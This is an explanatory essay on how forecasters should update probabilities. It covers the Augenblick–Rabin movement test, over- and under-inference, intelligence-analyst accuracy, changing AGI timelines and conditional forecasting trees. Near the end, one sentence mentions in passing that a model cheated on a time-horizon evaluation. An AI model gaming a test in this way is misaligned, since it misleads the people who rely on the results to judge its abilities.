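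Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a public model will pass a certain test by the end of the year. She then goes to 80%, 40%, 75% and 30%, and the model fails (invented figures). Her total movement is

0.3² + 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.45² + 0.3² = 0.665

Her total movement of 0.665 is 2.7 times the expected 0.25. She may have overreacted, or she may just have had an eventful year. Movement can't be negative, so a coherent forecaster has at most a 5% chance of a total above 5, since otherwise her average would exceed 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin prove that this limit can be lowered to about 2.1, and their simulations suggest that the true limit is near 1.3. Her total is well below all three.

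A single path can't prove that a forecaster moves too little, either. The forecast that climbed from 50% to 100% in one-point steps had a total movement of only 0.005, and a coherent forecaster had an even chance of producing it.

The test becomes useful when there are many paths. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to a forecasting tournament in which about 3,400 volunteers gave probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. The excess seems to be a personal trait, since among volunteers who made an above-average number of forecasts, those who moved too much in the first half of the year strongly tended to do so in the second half. Prices for sports bets on the exchange Betfair came much closer to passing the test. They moved about 5% too much, or about 1% when the smallest trades were excluded.

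### Too much for weak evidence, too little for strong

In Edwards's poker-chip experiments, people updated too little, which seems to contradict the tournament result. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that the direction of the error depends on the strength of the evidence. They mention a survey of more than 500 older laboratory treatments of this kind, none of which used a signal that was right less than 60% of the time.

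They gave 500 people a similar task with 16 strengths of evidence, including much weaker ones. Each person began with even odds between two possibilities and saw a single signal, so if the signal was right 55% of the time, the correct answer was 55%. People updated too much when a signal was right less than 60% of the time and too little when it was right at least two thirds of the time. They estimated the crossover at 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, or 2.5 decibans.

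The researchers fitted a curve to the answers. If S is the natural logarithm of the true likelihood ratio, people behaved on average as if that logarithm were 0.88 × S^0.76. The table applies the curve to a forecast of 50%.

| True likelihood ratio | Weight in decibans | Correct forecast | Typical forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 0.2 | 51% | 52% |
| 1.25 | 1 | 56% | 57% |
| 1.8 | 2.5 | 64% | 64% |
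| 4 | 6 | 80% | 76% |
| 10 | 10 | 91% | 84% |

The errors for weak evidence are small in the table, but they can add up. Suppose a forecaster at 20% hears ten independent rumours about an unreleased model over a few months, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. She should end at 39%. If she overreacts to each rumour as much as the curve predicts, she will end at 52%. The second figure assumes that the laboratory result carries over to rumours heard one at a time. People who were shown several signals together paid too little attention to the number of signals.

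Bettors and investors seem to make the same errors with real money. Augenblick and colleagues applied the movement test to more than 20,000 sporting events and to 955 expiry dates for options on the S&P 500 share index. News is usually weak evidence about an outcome months away and much stronger evidence about one days away. Option prices moved too much when the expiry date was far off, and the excess disappeared or reversed in the last two weeks. Sports bets showed the same broad pattern. This evidence is less direct than the experiment, because prices also reflect investors' attitudes to risk and nobody could observe how strong each piece of news was.

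An AI forecaster should be most wary of overreacting to the small items that reach her every day, such as an employee's hint or a two-point lead on a leaderboard. She is more likely to underreact to a rare strong result, such as a model finishing a task she had thought was years away.

### Small, frequent changes

In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied which habits were associated with accuracy in the same tournament. They followed 515 people who worked alone on up to 481 questions over four years. A typical forecaster gave an initial probability and changed it once, by about 20 percentage points.

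Forecasters who made small, frequent changes to their forecasts averaged a Brier score of 0.29, and those who made large, infrequent changes averaged 0.43. The Brier score measures squared error, and here it runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. The researchers sorted people by their habits on one set of questions and scored them on another, so the gap doesn't come from a few lucky questions.

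Forecasters who made small changes did better mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed less correction, so their success doesn't show that everyone should make smaller changes. Those who made frequent changes started no better than others but improved as the question went on. When the researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts with each change 30% smaller, the errors grew by up to 4%. Making each change 20% to 30% larger reduced the errors by 0.3%. By that measure, people were underreacting slightly.

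But by the movement test, people in the same tournament moved too much. Both results can be right, because a forecaster who only partly corrects a bad first guess can look as if she overreacted to news. Suppose she starts at 90% when the evidence supports only 60%, then realises she was overconfident and goes to 80%. A larger change would have improved her final forecast. But the test counts her change as excess movement, because it measures her movement as 0.01 while her uncertainty grew from 0.09 to 0.16.

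Some forecasters received about an hour of training in base rates (how often similar events had happened before), combining sources and revising forecasts. They were 8% to 10% more accurate than untrained forecasters, and their changes were 12% smaller, although nobody had told them to make smaller changes. Starting from a base rate probably left them with less to correct later.

These results come from political questions, on which news mostly arrives in small pieces. Atanasov and colleagues warn that small forecast changes may not indicate skill in fields where large shifts are common, such as drug trials, in which a few announcements carry most of the information. Major model releases may resemble drug trials more than political events.

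### Whether secret information makes forecasts better

Canadian intelligence analysts have one of the best public records of any group with access to secrets. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 numerical probability forecasts that one unit made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average squared error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.074. Giving the overall frequency of the predicted events as the forecast every time would have produced an error of 0.24.

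When the analysts were wrong about the odds, they were usually too cautious. Events they called 75% likely happened more often than that, and events they called 25% likely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes corrected most of this by raising the odds of every forecast to the power 2.2, which turns a forecast of 75% into 92%. This reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 13 percentage points to 4. They chose 2.2 because it fitted these forecasts best, so it would probably work a little less well on new ones.

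This record doesn't show how much secret information contributed, because no outsiders answered the same questions. The analysts' forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, but the analysts' questions may have been easier. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, praised the work but worried about "apple-orange comparisons". Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because it was unclear whether the predicted event had happened. Counting these in a neutral way raised the error only to 0.090.

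Few other agencies could be checked like this. Most intelligence organisations don't track how accurate their forecasts are, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021).

Stastny and Lehner compared two ways of using secret information inside the US government: ordinary intelligence reports and a prediction market in which intelligence staff traded on the outcomes of events. The reports rarely gave numbers, so analysts read them and estimated the probability that each one implied. The market was more accurate than these estimates, but the analysts' own forecasts, made after reading the reports, were marginally more accurate than the market. Their estimates of what a report implied also closely followed their own opinions, so it is doubtful that the study measured the accuracy of the reports at all. People with security clearances produced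 both the reports and the market's forecasts, so the comparison couldn't show whether secret information helps.

The claim that superforecasters using only public information beat intelligence analysts who could read classified material is less settled than popular accounts such as *how to update your outdated beliefs faster than everyone else* suggest. The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market, and the superforecasters' forecasts may have been combined in a better way. Atanasov and colleagues cite earlier work in which polls of forecasters beat prediction markets once the researchers gave more weight to people with good records. A fair test would give both groups the same questions on the same days, combine their answers in the same way and vary only their access to secrets.

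Even if the claim is true of politics, it may not hold for AI, because a developer may already have the score that an outsider is trying to guess, whereas no secret file contains next year's election result. Buck's estimate that a job inside a frontier company gives about 2.5 months of foresight suggests that the advantage is real but short-lived.

### A wrong level and a wrong update

Two forecasters read the same report, which has a likelihood ratio of 4. One moves from 5% to 17%, and the other from 40% to 73%. Both updated by the right amount, though at least one of them must have started from the wrong probability. A forecaster can get either the probability or the size of the update wrong without getting the other wrong, so the two need different checks.

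The usual check on probability levels is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. This check can completely miss bad updating. Augenblick and Rabin describe a person who forgets all earlier evidence and responds correctly to the latest item each time. Events she calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts swing back and forth without settling.

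The movement test has the opposite weakness. In one simulation, forecasters started at 60% when they should have started at 50%, then updated correctly. Even with 100 paths, the test detected the error only 6% of the time, which is about how often it wrongly flags a perfect forecaster.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave an average probability of 2.3% that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. An AI did so in July 2025. Both groups' forecasts were clearly too low, but the experts gave this result 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, so it is nearly 6 decibans of evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. One result can't show which group forecasts better in general.

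To judge how well the experts and superforecasters update, one would have to know how far they moved their other AI forecasts after the Olympiad. Someone who gave the result a 2% chance should conclude that she was probably underestimating AI progress in general, and raise her forecasts for related skills too. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert still put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The institute thinks the median expert is substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. But its definition of AGI requires a system to outdo a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a forecaster could accept every benchmark result and still doubt that such a system is near.

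### The changing dates of Kokotajlo and Lifland

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, have unusually full public records of their forecasts. The table gives each forecaster's median year for the arrival of AGI. They now define AGI as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but their earlier forecasts used various definitions.

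| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Newspapers covered the 2025 move to later dates as a retreat, and several made it look bigger than it was by comparing 2027, the most likely year in the scenario, with a later median. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out.

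In early 2026, both men reversed course and moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI agents were improving at programming faster than they had expected. The dates alone can't show whether a reversal like this is an overreaction. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could come from a perfect forecaster if we don't know how uncertain she was. An 18-month move should be rare for someone who is 90% sure that AGI will arrive within a year of her median, but it may be common for someone whose range spans decades.

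The test works if we turn the dates into probabilities of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2029. Suppose, for illustration, that Kokotajlo's probability of that event changed by about 10 points each time he moved his median by a year. The squares of all his changes between April 2025 and April 2026 would then add up to about 0.05. For a forecast near 50%, the expected total by the time the question resolves is 0.25. His total for the year would be about a fifth of that, which isn't excessive.

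Some of these changes came from the forecasters' modeling rather than from new evidence. Lifland attributes his move to 2033 in July 2025 partly to corrections to the pair's forecasting model, and his move to 2035 in November to early results from a new one. Bayes' theorem doesn't limit how far a forecaster should move after finding a mistake in her calculations. But if corrections keep moving a forecast by years, its stated range should be wide enough to allow for further corrections.

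Lifland's earlier record raises a different doubt, because every change listed between 2021 and April 2025 made his date earlier. In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at a little over 10%. By mid-2024 his median for AGI was 2035, which implies at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2036. If the two terms mean roughly the same thing, Carlsmith's limit implies that a coherent forecaster had at most about a one-in-five chance of such a rise. That is suggestive but far from conclusive, especially since people now pay attention to the forecasters who moved in this direction. Lifland's own explanation is that his early probabilities were too low. He wrote in 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks, and in 2021 he had been discounting forecasts that AI would arrive soon because he thought people who work on AI were inclined to make them.

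### Why Metaculus dates moved later

On Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, the median date for the first general AI system was 2031 in December 2024. By July 2026 it had moved to October 2032. If time horizons doubled every four months, they grew more than twentyfold over that period. Stubbornness may explain why the date moved later while benchmark scores rose, but there are several other possible explanations.

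A median date can move later just because time passes. Suppose the crowd thought that a general AI system had the same chance of arriving each month if it hadn't arrived already. The median wait would then stay the same, so after 19 months without an arrival, the median date would have moved 19 months later, from about the middle of 2031 to early 2033. The actual median was a few months earlier than that, so on this assumption other news had moved it slightly earlier. The martingale property still holds, because it applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed date, and that probability falls a little in each month without an arrival.

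The assumption matters a great deal. If the crowd had thought an arrival before mid-2026 almost impossible, it would have learned nothing from the first 19 months passing without one, and its median should not have moved. A move to October 2032 would then mean that the crowd found the progress disappointing. Choosing between these readings requires the crowd's full distribution of dates from December 2024, not just the median.

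Rising benchmark scores are evidence for an earlier date only if they rise faster than the forecaster expected. Even then, the benchmarks may have little to do with the capability the forecaster expects to come last. To count as general on Metaculus, a system must be able to assemble a complicated model car when connected to suitable robotic equipment. A forecaster who thinks robotics will come last could watch a model solve every problem in FrontierMath and hardly change their forecast.

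A forecaster isn't necessarily better than the crowd just because the crowd keeps moving towards her forecasts. In an invented example, the crowd gives 80% to each of ten events, a bolder forecaster gives 98%, and eight of the events happen. She is closer to the truth on those eight, but her average squared error is 0.19 and the crowd's is 0.16, because her two misses add more error than she avoids on the other eight.

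### Writing down updates in advance

Most of these arguments would be easier to settle if forecasters had said beforehand how each result would change their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute has used a method called a conditional tree for this. The forecaster picks an event that will resolve soon, lists its possible outcomes, and gives the probability of each outcome and the forecast she would make if it happened. She can then divide each branch again by the outcomes of a later event.

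Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that by the end of 2028 a public model will be able to complete month-long software projects half the time. She expects a new time-horizon measurement for the best public model by June 2027. All figures here are illustrative.

| Best time horizon by June 2027 | Chance | Her forecast afterwards | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 hours | 50% | 60% | 2.25 |
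| 40 to 100 hours | 30% | 25% | 0.5 |
| Below 40 hours | 20% | 12.5% | 0.21 |

The weighted average of the third column is 40%, as it must be. If she had written 60%, 40% and 30%, the average would be 48%, and she would know that either her 40% or one of the branches was wrong. Carlsmith found this mistake in his own estimate.

The tree also shows which results are worth waiting for. One simple measure of an event's value of information is the movement she expects from it:

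0.5 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.275² = 0.042

A forecaster who puts the probability at 40% has an uncertainty, measured as variance, of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and she expects this one measurement to remove about 17% of it. A newspaper leak that has a 10% chance of appearing would raise her forecast to 55%, while its absence would lower it to just over 38%. She therefore expects watching for the leak to remove 0.0025, or about 1% of her uncertainty. If she thinks more about leaks than about measurements, she is probably focusing on the wrong evidence.

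In June 2027, anyone can compare her actual update with the one she wrote down. If the horizon is 120 hours and she moves only to 45%, she has to explain why. She may have a good reason. The testers may have changed their tasks, as METR did in January 2026, or the model may have cheated, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. She can prepare for these cases by naming the test version and adding a branch for an unusable result. If she still departs from her tree repeatedly, always toward her old forecast, she is underreacting.

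Carlsmith worried that people writing a tree in advance can't feel how a powerful model will strike them once they see it, so they may write down changes that are too small. In that case, the forecaster should trust her later judgment over the tree, but record the difference and write larger changes into her next tree.

Checking whether a forecaster updates badly or has just been unlucky takes many questions. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their test until the total movement in the data is at least 3, which takes about 12 resolved questions that started at 50%. Even with that many, the test would miss most errors. In their simulations of people who gave every piece of evidence 20% too much weight, the test caught the error 23% of the time with 30 questions and 62% of the time with 100. An AI forecaster could collect 100 resolved questions in a few years by forecasting each new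 model's benchmark scores. Many of those questions would count for less, though, because they would depend on the same few releases. If she forecasts only the date of AGI, she will have at most one resolved question.
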